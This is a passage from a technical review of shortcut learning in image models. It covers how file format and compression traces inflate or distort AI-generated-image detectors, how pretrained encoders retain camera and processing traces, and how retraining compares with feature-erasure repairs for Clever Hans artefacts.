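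B-Free and Dual Data Alignment, the two detectors trained on aligned images, have much smaller format gaps than NPR and GAPL. SimplicityPrevails has an even smaller gap, and its method is much simpler. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a frozen DINOv3 encoder and reached an average accuracy of 96.5% on GenImage. The choice of encoder probably explains much of the detector's small format gap.

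CuRe combines both kinds of repair. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, first saved the generated training pictures as JPEGs to match the photographs. They then changed what the encoder learns. Instead of sorting images into two classes, it receives a blend of a photograph and a generated picture,

x_α = (1 − α) · x_real + α · x_gen,

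and has to estimate α, the share that comes from the generated picture.

Because blending also changes an image's content, Cui and colleagues blended photographs with photographs and generated pictures with generated pictures as well. They derived 128 directions from the encoder's 1,024 dimensions. These directions respond strongly to a change from real to generated but weakly to other blends and to differences in content. The final linear classifier uses only those 128 directions.

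Cui and colleagues also plotted the outputs of CuRe's encoder, a version of PE-Core, after ordinary two-class training and after their own training on blends. Two-class training made the encoder separate images of different JPEG quality more clearly, while training on blends mixed them together. This fits CuRe's low format gap, but nobody has measured how much the JPEG files, the blending task, the 128 directions and the encoder each reduce the gap.

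The table cannot show which repairs work better than others, because the detectors differ in their encoders and training images as well as in how their makers dealt with format.

A detector can also have a low format gap because it performs poorly on every format. RIGID, the training-free detector that adds noise to an image, has a gap of only 2.4, but its average AUROC is 52.0%, which is close to chance. The gap is useful only alongside the average or the worst pairing.

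The test also does not remove encoding history. In eight of the 24 sets, the released photographs are mostly JPEGs and the generated pictures are mostly PNG or WebP files. Traces of that difference can remain after the images are saved again, and a detector that relied entirely on those traces could still have a gap near zero.

The released files may also explain why the two studies' results for AIDE differ. Its format gap is 13.3, slightly below UnivFD's 14.9, although its ATS for JPEG was seven times UnivFD's. RAISE photographs had never been JPEGs, so the first save changed AIDE's scores a lot. Many of the photographs in the 24 sets were already JPEGs, so another save would have little effect. UnivFD's low starting scores probably also contributed by limiting its ATS but not its format gap.

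B-Free does well on JPEG compression in BIAS-ID but has a gap of 7.6 here. This may be partly because the 16 pairings also include WebP and simulated reposting, which resizes images, and B-Free is more sensitive to shrinking than to JPEG.

### Linear classifiers and fine-tuning on the same images

A supplementary experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a repair. They trained several classifiers on the same 323,997 images from GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset, using two encoders already trained to match images with text, MoE-ViE and a large version of PE-Core.

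Each encoder had two classifiers, a linear one trained with the encoder frozen and another trained with LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights in place but adds small trainable matrices to some layers, so the encoder's outputs can change. Both classifiers used 448-pixel crops at native resolution, which largely preserve compression traces.

To repair the dataset, Xu and colleagues saved every generated training picture as a JPEG with the quantisation tables and colour settings of a randomly chosen photograph. They did not re-encode the photographs, so this is asymmetric re-encoding, but it uses the whole range of the photographs' settings instead of one fixed quality.

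The last column gives the average AUROC after the repair when photographs and generated pictures are in the same version.

| Classifier | Encoder | Gap before repair | Gap after repair | Same-version AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MoE-ViE | 5.94 | 2.92 | 94.65% |
| Linear | PE-Core | 18.23 | 8.92 | 95.20% |
| LoRA | MoE-ViE | 44.61 | 35.22 | 78.31% |
| LoRA | PE-Core | 33.26 | 22.16 | 89.66% |

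Aligning the JPEG settings halved the linear classifiers' gaps on both encoders. The fine-tuned models' gaps fell by 9 to 11 points, which was a smaller share of their original size. The gap fell by 21% on MoE-ViE, to 35.22 points, and by 33% on PE-Core, to 22.16 points.

Xu and colleagues attribute the large initial gaps to combining native-resolution crops with fine-tuning. The crops preserve compression traces, and fine-tuning lets the encoder adapt to them. Before the repair, the fine-tuned models caught only 1.2% and 7.8% of generated JPEGs at the usual cut-off of 0.5, although their AUROC on GenImage itself was at least 98.5%.

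Resizing the whole image to 448 by 448 pixels damages those traces. With this resizing and the original, mismatched files, the fine-tuned models' gaps were only 5.36 and 8.82 points. Resizing repaired these models far more effectively than aligning the JPEG settings did. It also raised their average AUROC on the 24 released sets to 95.44% and 93.26%, compared with 82.52% and 88.47% using aligned files and native crops.

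Resizing helped the linear classifiers much less. Without alignment, it reduced their gaps only to 5.74 and 13.64 points, and their average AUROC on the 24 sets was lower than with native crops.

The traces in native crops explain why the gaps started high, but not why they stayed high once the JPEG settings matched. Image size may be part of the reason. Before cropping, the software enlarges any image whose shorter side is below 448 pixels. This affects some ImageNet photographs but none of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, which are 512 by 512 pixels, so only photographs would carry traces of enlargement in training. A fine-tuned encoder could learn those traces, and reposting, which also resizes images, could then affect its scores. Matching sizes as well as JPEG settings, as Grommelt and colleagues did, would test this.

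The last column shows that the fine-tuned models ranked images less well than the linear ones even when both classes were in the same version. They had probably adapted to other peculiarities of the training set, such as traces of one generator.

Fine-tuning does not always make a detector depend on format. Dual Data Alignment and B-Free both fine-tune their encoders, and their gaps are 6.9 and 7.6. Their training images match in content and size as well as format, which leaves fewer shortcuts to learn. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning was necessary with such images, because a linear classifier on a frozen encoder's outputs missed much of the remaining trace. A flexible model seems to need more thorough data repair than a linear classifier does.

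Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown how much alignment improved the linear classifiers. It changed their average AUROC on the 24 released sets by only 0.02 points for each encoder, but with PE-Core it raised the worst pairing from 57.53% to 77.14%.

### Subtracting the effect of format from the score

Xu and colleagues' own detector, SaySee, trains on no generated images. It uses the text side of the encoder to represent descriptions such as "an AI-generated image" and "a real image", and takes the difference between these representations as a direction, w. It represents an image x as a list of numbers, z(x). Its basic score is the projection ⟨z(x), w⟩, which measures how far the image lies along w.

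File format shifts these scores, and changing the descriptions does not help. When the team built directions from the names of image formats, these hardly separated compressed photographs from uncompressed ones, although the encoder's image outputs separated them almost perfectly. So they measured the shifts on photographs and subtracted them:

s(x) = ⟨z(x), w⟩ − b(z(x)).

The correction, b, takes three steps:

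1. Convert 211 photographs to 133 combinations of size and codec.
2. For each combination, record the encoder's average output and the average change in score, compared with a losslessly saved version whose shorter side is 1,024 pixels.
3. For a new image, estimate from the encoder's output how likely each combination is, and subtract the average change weighted by those probabilities.

In a hypothetical case, the encoder's output suggests an 80% chance of a WebP setting that raises scores by 0.9 and a 20% chance of a JPEG setting that lowers them by 0.1. The correction is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70. The detector never reads the file header, so the correction also applies to an image that was re-saved in a different format, provided the encoder's output still reflects the earlier format.

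SaySee makes similar corrections for image type, such as paintings and screenshots, and for subject matter. The next table shows the effect of all three.

| Encoder | Gap before | Gap after | Worst pairing before | Worst pairing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-ViE | 4.43 | 2.48 | 90.00% | 94.57% |
| PE-Core | 5.81 | 2.80 | 87.58% | 93.56% |

Almost all of this improvement comes from the format correction, which on its own raised the worst pairing on MoE-ViE to 94.45%. Twenty-five photographs were enough to get most of the benefit.

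The correction also worked for AVIF, HEIC, JPEG XL and JPEG 2000, which were not among the 133 combinations. On MoE-ViE, it cut the average gap for pairings with these formats from 4.54 to 1.90 points. The encoder's outputs for AVIF and HEIC files resemble those for WebP, so the detector applied mostly WebP corrections to them.

### Where the subtraction fails

The method assumes that a format shifts the scores of photographs and generated pictures equally. Let r be the shift for photographs and g the shift for generated pictures. The correction subtracts r from both, which returns photographs to their original scores but leaves generated pictures shifted by g − r. If r and g differ, no single offset for the format can correct both classes, and choosing the right offset for a picture would require knowing its label.

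The assumption doesn't hold for WebP, which on MoE-ViE raised photographs' scores by 0.90 standard deviations but hardly changed those of generated pictures. After the correction, the photographs' average was within 0.20 standard deviations of its original value, but the generated pictures' average had fallen by 1.03. On average, the correction replaced a tendency to flag WebP photographs with a tendency to miss generated pictures in WebP.

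This also shows up when the formats are swapped. The corrected detector's AUROC was 96.29% with photographs as released and generated pictures in WebP, and 99.03% with photographs in WebP and generated pictures as released. Estimating g would require generated images, which the method is designed to avoid, and the estimate might differ between generators.

### Both repairs on one classifier

Xu and colleagues also added their correction to the linear classifier trained on the original GenImage files. This allows a direct comparison of repairing the model with repairing the dataset, because the encoder, images and type of classifier are the same.

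| Repair to the linear classifier | MoE-ViE gap | MoE-ViE worst pairing | PE-Core gap | PE-Core worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 89.74% | 18.23 | 57.53% |
| JPEG settings aligned in training | 2.92 | 92.74% | 8.92 | 77.14% |
| Score correction | 3.04 | 92.52% | 5.32 | 89.41% |

The two repairs perform almost equally well on MoE-ViE. On PE-Core, the score correction is clearly better, although it lowers average AUROC on the 24 released sets from 95.45% to 95.17%.

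The test favours the score correction, however. The correction's 133 combinations include two of the four versions in the test, JPEG at quality 75 and WebP at quality 80, whereas the training repair dealt only with JPEG. Aligning WebP settings too, or testing both repairs on AVIF and HEIC files, would make the comparison fairer. Xu and colleagues did not report a classifier with both repairs, so it is unclear whether their benefits combine.

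The score correction needs only a few photographs and no retraining. But it shifts the scores, so anyone who adds it to an existing detector has to choose a new cut-off.

### Noise against shortcuts nobody has named

Aligning JPEG settings and subtracting a format's offset both require knowing which shortcut to remove. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, tried to weaken unknown shortcuts by adding noise during training. They had noticed that a detector's training loss dropped to about 0.2 within 100 steps and took this as a sign that the detector had found an easy shortcut.

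Their method, PiND, fine-tunes a PE-Core encoder with LoRA. A small network looks at the encoder's output for an image, together with a text representation of the correct label ("A real photo." or "A fake photo."). It then produces the average and spread of some random noise, with separate values for each dimension of the output:

noisy output = output + average + spread × random draw.

One classifier learns from the clean outputs and another from the noisy ones. Training minimizes the clean classifier's loss plus 0.2 times the noisy classifier's loss, updating the encoder and the noise network together. At test time the detector uses only the clean outputs and the clean classifier.

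Small disturbances are meant to disrupt fragile shortcuts more than stable generator traces. But shortcuts can also be stable. JPEG compression leaves strong, consistent marks, so noise might weaken a faint generator trace before it weakens those marks.

The table gives accuracy averaged over five test collections, and separately for Chameleon, where the gain was largest.

| Training | Five collections | Chameleon |
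|---|---|---|
| No noise | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Plain random noise | 90.3% | 83.7% |
| PiND | 94.8% | 92.4% |

The gain depends heavily on the weight of the noisy classifier's loss. Average accuracy was 87.7% at a weight of 0.6 and 85.1% at 1.0, both below the result without noise. Li and colleagues compared these weights on the same five collections, so 94.8% may be somewhat optimistic. PiND also improved three other encoders by 2.9 to 12.1 points.

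Much of the improvement may come from scores that fit the cut-off better. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points, while average precision, which measures ranking, rose from 97.0% to 98.4%. Average precision had little room to rise, but that is because the detector already ranked most images correctly without noise.

The training set makes it harder to interpret the result as a repair of shortcuts. It consisted of COCO photographs and copies of them passed through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder, so content and size already matched. A rapid fall in the loss could mean that the detector had found the autoencoder's trace, which is what it was meant to learn from these pairs. Li and colleagues do not describe matching the copies' compression to that of the photographs, so a format shortcut may also have been available.

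JPEG compression lowered PiND's accuracy on one benchmark from 97.4% to 95.2% at quality 95 and to 88.7% at quality 60, while the other detectors in the comparison scored at most 81.8% at either setting. This is good evidence of robustness to compression, but the tests never swapped formats between photographs and generated pictures, so PiND's reliance on format has not been measured. Testing the versions of PiND with and without noise on the 16 pairings would show whether the noise reduces that reliance.

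## Camera and processing traces in pretrained image encoders

A team that builds a detector on a downloaded encoder can clean its own images, but not the millions or billions of images used to pretrain the encoder. Ramos and colleagues tested how much information 47 such encoders retain about an image's processing and camera. Stojnić and colleagues, an overlapping group, then looked for the cause and tried to suppress these traces.

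### Predicting the settings from the encoder's output

The 47 encoders include vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, and supervised encoders, which learned to assign ImageNet's category labels. The rest are self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, which learned mostly by producing similar outputs for differently altered versions of the same picture.

To test for processing traces, Ramos and colleagues processed each ImageNet image with a randomly chosen setting. JPEG had six settings, which combined three qualities (75, 85 and 95) with two levels of colour detail. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the frozen encoder's output. Because the random settings were unrelated to image content, any accuracy above chance had to come from traces of the processing.

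The effect of the camera is harder to test because nobody can randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings. No photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets, and they masked the central 95% of every image so that its subject would not reveal the camera. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subjects and cameras correlate.

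The table gives the results for the more sensitive vision-language encoders.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | Above 80% |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | Above 80% |
| Resizing (half, original or double size) | 3 | 33.3% | Above 80% |
| Resizing algorithm | 4 | 25.0% | Well above chance |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | Above 30% |

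Supervised ConvNeXt encoders also did well on processing, while self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The groups differed less on cameras. In the conference version of the study, self-supervised encoders seemed to retain little information about the camera, but Ramos and colleagues later corrected how they applied the mask. In the corrected results, all three types predict camera attributes well above chance, and self-supervised encoders are the best on some.

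### When processing outweighs content

An encoder could retain these traces without them affecting how it represents objects. To test this, Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar encoder outputs. For each test image, they built one training set in which only images of the same category shared its JPEG setting, and another in which only images of other categories shared it.

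In one example with a vision-language ConvNeXt, 4 of the 10 nearest neighbours were in the test image's category when every image had the same setting. The number rose to 8 when only images in that category shared the test image's setting, and fell to 2 when only images in other categories did. Across the whole test, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most affected and self-supervised ones the least.

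These arrangements are extreme. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when the training images had random settings than when all settings were identical. It was also only slightly lower when all the training images had one setting and the test image had another. Researchers usually test robustness this second way, which can miss the problem because most of the harm comes from a correlation between setting and category.

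To test the effect of the camera, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its counterpart in a collection. At least one encoder did this nearly perfectly when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the counterpart, but succeeded less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

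Some of this effect may come from visible differences. The cameras set exposure and white balance automatically, so two photographs of the same scene could differ in brightness and colour. The result is good evidence that camera type affects retrieval, but weaker evidence that imperceptible traces are responsible.

### Two explanations for the traces

Ramos and colleagues suspected that the groups differ because self-supervised training heavily alters its images with colour changes, blur and conversion to grey. These augmentations disturb the traces that processing leaves. To test this, they trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without them. The augmentations greatly reduced how well a classifier could predict the processing settings, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it could predict the camera. Augmentations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP doesn't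 use heavy ones and still retains less JPEG information than other vision-language encoders.

Stojnić and colleagues proposed that encoders learn the traces as shortcuts during pretraining. In Re-LAION-2B, a large web collection, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network trained to predict the caption could use traces of the lens as a clue.

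They first measured the association between JPEG settings and categories in two versions of ImageNet, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 for the version with 1,000 categories and 0.067 for the larger one with about 21,000. Both associations are very weak, since with so many categories, chance alone would produce values of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 under the standard formula. Networks pretrained on the larger version were more sensitive to processing and cameras, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two versions also differ in size and content.

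A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each of the 1,000 categories one of 22 JPEG settings, then re-saved every training image, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at each of several values of p.

At p = 0, a classifier could predict the JPEG setting from the network's output only slightly better than chance. As p increased, it became more accurate at predicting not only the JPEG setting but also resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although only the JPEG settings had been linked to the categories. Strong links also made the network less accurate at recognising objects in the original test images, but more accurate on test images with the same link between setting and category. Selecting networks by their accuracy on an ordinary held-out split, which would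 contain that link, would therefore have favoured the worst ones.

The range of JPEG settings was the same at every value of p, so the increase must come from the correlation. The difference between p = 0 and the original ImageNet files is harder to interpret, because random re-saving breaks the correlation but also trains the network to recognise each category at many levels of compression, much as augmentation does.

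Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on Stable Diffusion pictures of the same categories, all saved with one high-quality JPEG setting. A classifier could still predict JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy and resizing with 61.6%. They suggest that the generator reproduces processing traces from its training photographs, and the links between those traces and image content. But a network may respond to compression even if compression was never a useful clue in training, and saving every training image with the same setting would not suppress that response. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the 29.9% requires any learned correlation.

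Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from Re-LAION-2B. The association between caption topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by the camera in retrieval and the least accurate at recognising objects. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the camera settings followed a less clear pattern.

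### A linear layer that suppresses JPEG traces

Someone who has only the finished encoder can't change its training images or augmentations. For this case, Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer, f, that transforms the encoder's output x into a list of numbers of the same length. A linear classifier, h, is trained to predict the JPEG setting from f(x). Training alternates for ten rounds between improving h with f fixed and changing f to make h fail. The labels are easy to produce, since anyone can re-save ImageNet images at known settings.

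When f is training, it minimises

loss = αK + βS + γU,

where, for N images and M possible settings,

K = −(1/N) Σ log σ(f(xᵢ)·xᵢ / τ)

S = −(1/N²) Σ log(1 − σ(f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ) / τ)), summed over pairs i ≠ j with the same JPEG setting

U = (1/N) Σ KL(1/M ‖ h(f(xᵢ))).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are α = 40, β = 20 and γ = 1. K keeps each new output close to the original. U is zero when h gives every setting the same probability and grows as h's predictions become more confident.

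S is the contrastive separation term, which pushes apart the outputs of images that share a setting. With τ = 0.1, a pair whose dot product is 0.2 adds 2.13 to the sum, compared with 0.69 for a dot product of zero and 0.13 for −0.2. To see why this suppresses a format trace, suppose that each output is a content part plus an offset o common to all images with that setting. The dot product of two outputs is then

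(cᵢ + o)·(cⱼ + o) = cᵢ·cⱼ + cᵢ·o + cⱼ·o + o·o.

The first three terms vary in sign from pair to pair, but o·o is never negative, so lowering the dot products across many pairs shrinks the offset. This also pushes apart some images of the same object, but such pairs are rare with 1,000 categories.

Stojnić and colleagues compared the layer to augmentation on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet files. For the augmented version, they added colour changes, blur and conversion to grey during training. The first four rows give a classifier's accuracy at predicting each attribute, so lower is better.

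| Measure | Chance | No repair | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera manufacturer | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Aperture | 5.9% | 11.9% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Object recognition | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The layer removed 6.1 of the 20.6 points by which JPEG prediction exceeded chance, or about 30%. Although its training used only JPEG labels, it also removed about 24% of the excess for resizing and 35% for camera manufacturer. Aperture prediction hardly changed, and object recognition fell by 1.0 point. Augmentation achieved about as much, with about the same loss in object recognition. Combining the two removed 61% of the excess for JPEG and lowered object recognition by 1.7 points.

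Both repairs also reduced how much the traces interfered with recognition. Without a repair, accuracy differed by 2.7 points depending on whether images from the test image's own category or those from other categories shared its JPEG setting. Augmentation reduced the difference to 1.4 points, the layer to 0.8 and both together to 0.3. Stojnić and colleagues report that the layer reduced sensitivity to the traces in pretrained encoders including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, while maintaining or slightly improving object recognition.

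A linear layer may make JPEG information harder to use without removing it. Suppose the layer multiplies the output by a matrix A that has an inverse. A linear classifier with weights w on the original output then has an exact equivalent on the new one, with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw:

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·x.

A matrix can destroy information that a linear classifier could use only if it maps some directions to zero, as methods that erase a direction do. A matrix that only shrinks the JPEG directions reduces their effect on the distances between images, which would explain why interference fell further than predictability. But a detector trained on files whose format matches the label could recover the shrunken directions by giving them large weights. Rescaling the layer's outputs so that every direction varies equally, then retraining the JPEG classifier, would show how much the layer had removed.

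Suppressing the traces sometimes helps on unfamiliar images. Augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. Much of that gain may have little to do with file history, since training on grey and blurred images directly prepares the model for sketches. The linear layer is a better test of suppressing the traces because it learns only from JPEG settings. It helped many of the encoders most sensitive to processing, but sometimes harmed less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

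Removing format traces may also remove evidence that helps detect generated images. Using nearest-neighbour classification, the ResNet-50 trained on original ImageNet files averaged 57.3% accuracy at distinguishing real images from generated ones. Networks trained with strong links between JPEG setting and category did better, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to greater sensitivity to fine detail. But the test includes the generators in Wang and colleagues' collection, where real and generated images may differ in format, so some of the improvement could come from that difference. Stojnić and colleagues did not test detection after adding the linear layer.

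### Cleaning only the new dataset

With a frozen encoder, normalising the new training images stops format from predicting the new label, but the encoder still represents format. In Ramos and colleagues' random arrangement, settings unrelated to the category reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that normalising is often good enough. It works only while the data stay balanced. If a team later adds a batch of generated pictures in a new format and retrains, the classifier can learn the association between format and label from the same encoder outputs.

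Normalisation can also miss part of the trace. Digital pathology slides carry traces of the hospital's staining and of the scanner. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) adjusted the slides' colours with a standard method, then trained classifiers on frozen encoders using data in which hospital and label were perfectly correlated. Several classifiers had an AUROC near zero because the adjusted slides kept enough of each hospital's colour statistics for the classifiers to rely on.

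Correcting the encoder's outputs doesn't reliably solve this either. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, which estimates each hospital's typical shift and scaling of the outputs and reverses them, much as Xu and colleagues' correction subtracts a format's effect from a score. ComBat lowered a measure of both accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, classifier and dataset. The average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points.

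A team with suitable data can instead change the encoder. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes how to fine-tune pathology encoders with LoRA on images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners. This needs no diagnostic labels, but somebody has to stain and scan the same tissue more than once.

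## Retraining versus erasing a feature for source tags and coloured patches

A visible mark is easier to test than a compression trace, because anyone can cut it out of one picture or paste it into another. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did both with a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 Flickr photographs of 20 kinds of objects. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark.

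The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older method that summarises local patterns in eight regions of an image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. Its mean average precision over all 20 categories was 60.0%, compared with 72.1% for a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. On horses the two scored almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels, to find out which pixels mattered. The neural network's largest shares fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse when the team edited the tag out of one such picture, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag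 in. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

These tests used only a few pictures, so they don't show how much accuracy depended on the tag. The tag can't explain most of the model's success, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The team clustered the heatmaps and found that the model also relied on hurdles and other signs of riding competitions. Deleting every tag from the training set would have left those cues in place.

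The same clustering showed that the neural network had learned a format signal. It recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. The team had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand.

### Adding the artefact or erasing it

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) developed two repairs for artefacts, their term for marks like the horse tag. The augmentative repair, on the dataset side, adds the artefact to training pictures from every class and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates one class. The projective repair, on the model side, keeps the network's weights and erases the artefact from its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

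For the projective repair, the team collects activations for pictures with and without the artefact and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give the artefact's direction, v. The reference, z, is the average activation of pictures without the artefact. The repair replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − v(vᵀ(h − z)).

The term vᵀ(h − z) measures how far the picture lies from the reference along v. Subtracting that amount along v gives every picture the same value in that direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if v = (1, 0), z = (2, 5) and h = (9, 4), then h′ = (2, 4).

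The augmentative repair can also work inside the network, which suits artefacts that look different in every picture. The formula stays the same, but z now comes from pictures with the artefact, so the formula adds the artefact. The team then retrains only the later layers.

### Which repair worked better

Anders and colleagues did not report scores for retraining and feature erasure in one table, and they contaminated the test pictures themselves for both repairs only in their experiment with handwritten digits. They coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and trained networks on the result. These networks scored about 99% on an ordinary test set, but some fell to about 10%, which is chance, when every test digit had that colour.

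Augmentative retraining brought accuracy on the coloured digits close to the ordinary level. Projection also improved on the unrepaired networks, but accuracy still fell slightly as the share of coloured digits rose, and it varied widely between colours. Retraining seems to have worked better in this test.

The team applied the augmentative repair to VGG-16, a convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet categories, and compared it with a copy given the same extra training on unaltered pictures. The repair helped most with a pattern of puzzle pieces in the category "jigsaw puzzle". Adding this pattern to every test picture made the unrepaired copy's accuracy collapse, while the repaired network kept about 50%. The repair also helped clearly with a watermark on pictures of cartons and slightly with mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. It made little difference for rounded picture corners, which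 hardly affected either network. Accuracy on clean pictures did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

The evidence for projection on photographs is weaker. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images, coloured bandages appear only beside benign moles, so a network may treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Anders and colleagues added the estimated bandage direction to the activations rather than pasting bandages onto images of other lesions. At the network's fourth layer, the addition cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and projection restored it to 0.96.

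This test is nearly circular, because projecting along v removes anything added along v, whether or not v represents bandages. At the input layer, for example, adding v made "benign mole" less likely, so v did not represent the bandages, yet projection still raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.38 to 0.83. The heatmaps are better evidence. At layer 10, projection reduced the relevance of real bandages and increased that of the lesions, but the team shows only three examples.

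Projection takes much less computation than retraining, which took ten epochs for each artefact on ImageNet. But Anders and colleagues acknowledge that without retraining, the network cannot learn a better feature to replace the one projection removed.

### What erasing removes

Erasing an artefact also removes any useful information that shares its direction. Suppose the network reads its task along a direction w, also of length one, and the cosine between v and w is 0.5. Take z as zero for simplicity. A clean picture with a task signal of strength s has the activation h = sw, and its component along v is 0.5s. After projection, the reading along w is

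wᵀh′ = s − 0.5 × 0.5s = 0.75s.

Erasing the artefact direction removes a quarter of the task signal, even though the picture never contained the artefact. In general, the share lost is the square of the cosine between the artefact and task directions. Retraining the final classifier would recover some of the loss, because the remaining activation has length √0.75 s, or about 0.87s, and a new classifier could align its weights with that activation's new direction.

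The losses add up when a team erases several artefacts. If ten perpendicular artefact directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with the task direction, erasing them all removes 10 × 0.3² = 90% of the signal.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, saw this kind of collapse on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. They trained networks on ten classes and placed up to ten background objects in half the pictures of one class. Erasing the directions for all ten objects from a ResNet-18 cut its accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. In another network, the cosine between one object's direction and the average direction of a bird class was 0.90.

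Real photographs show the same overlap. In ISIC 2019, the direction that Bareeva and colleagues estimated for light reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for diagnosis.

Anders and colleagues had a similar problem with a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". They had estimated the collar direction from pictures of men alone, and it also responded to uncovered ears and, in pictures of women, sometimes to long hair or a pearl necklace. At layer 10, projection corrected 3.1% of the network's errors on women but introduced errors in 0.9% of the pictures it had classified correctly. At the network's overall accuracy of 94%, that is about 2 corrections and 8 new errors per 1,000 pictures of women.

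*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a form of erasure that keeps the readings along other named concepts unchanged. This would preserve the whole task signal in the example above. But if a picture also contains the artefact at strength a, its reading along w is s + 0.5a, and leaving that reading unchanged also preserves the artefact's contribution of 0.5a.

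### When the artefact survives

Erasing a poorly estimated direction can leave most of the artefact in place. Bareeva and colleagues tested estimated directions by pasting artefacts into pictures and comparing each direction with the actual change in activations. For a green box in the bird pictures, the weights of a linear classifier trained on a ResNet-18's activations had a cosine of only 0.10 with the actual change. A second method, based on how average activations change when the artefact is present, reached 0.82. The share of the box's signal that erasing removes is roughly the square of the cosine, so about 1% with the classifier's weights and 68% with the second method. A classifier's weights can point the wrong way because they also have to compensate for unrelated variation in the activations.

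This matters for the earlier bandage result because Anders and colleagues estimated their direction from classifier weights. Bareeva and colleagues estimated a bandage direction the same way, for a VGG-16 and from real ISIC pictures. Its cosine with the actual change was 0.235, so erasing it would remove about 6% of the signal. They used a different layer and pasted bandages, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason to doubt the near-perfect recovery in the original test.

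The example pictures can also mislead. All the ImageNet stole pictures that had rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. At layer 10, projection mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased.

Even a careful estimate can miss an artefact that does not shift activations in one consistent direction. A tag might appear as light text on dark pictures and dark text on light ones, raising an activation by 2 in half the cases and lowering it by 2 in the other half. The average stays the same, so comparing averages gives no direction to erase, but a later layer can still detect the tag from the size of the change.

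The artefact's influence can also spread to other parts of the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which birds' backgrounds, land or water, usually match their type, and with a similar set of cars. They ran each picture through a network twice, with and without the misleading cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the clean version and measured how much of the cue's effect on the score disappeared:

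W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the clean picture).

A value near 1 means that the replacement undid the cue's effect. In most pictures, W fell and stayed low, typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread beyond its original location. The best layer for a replacement came before this point in 83% to 91% of cases.

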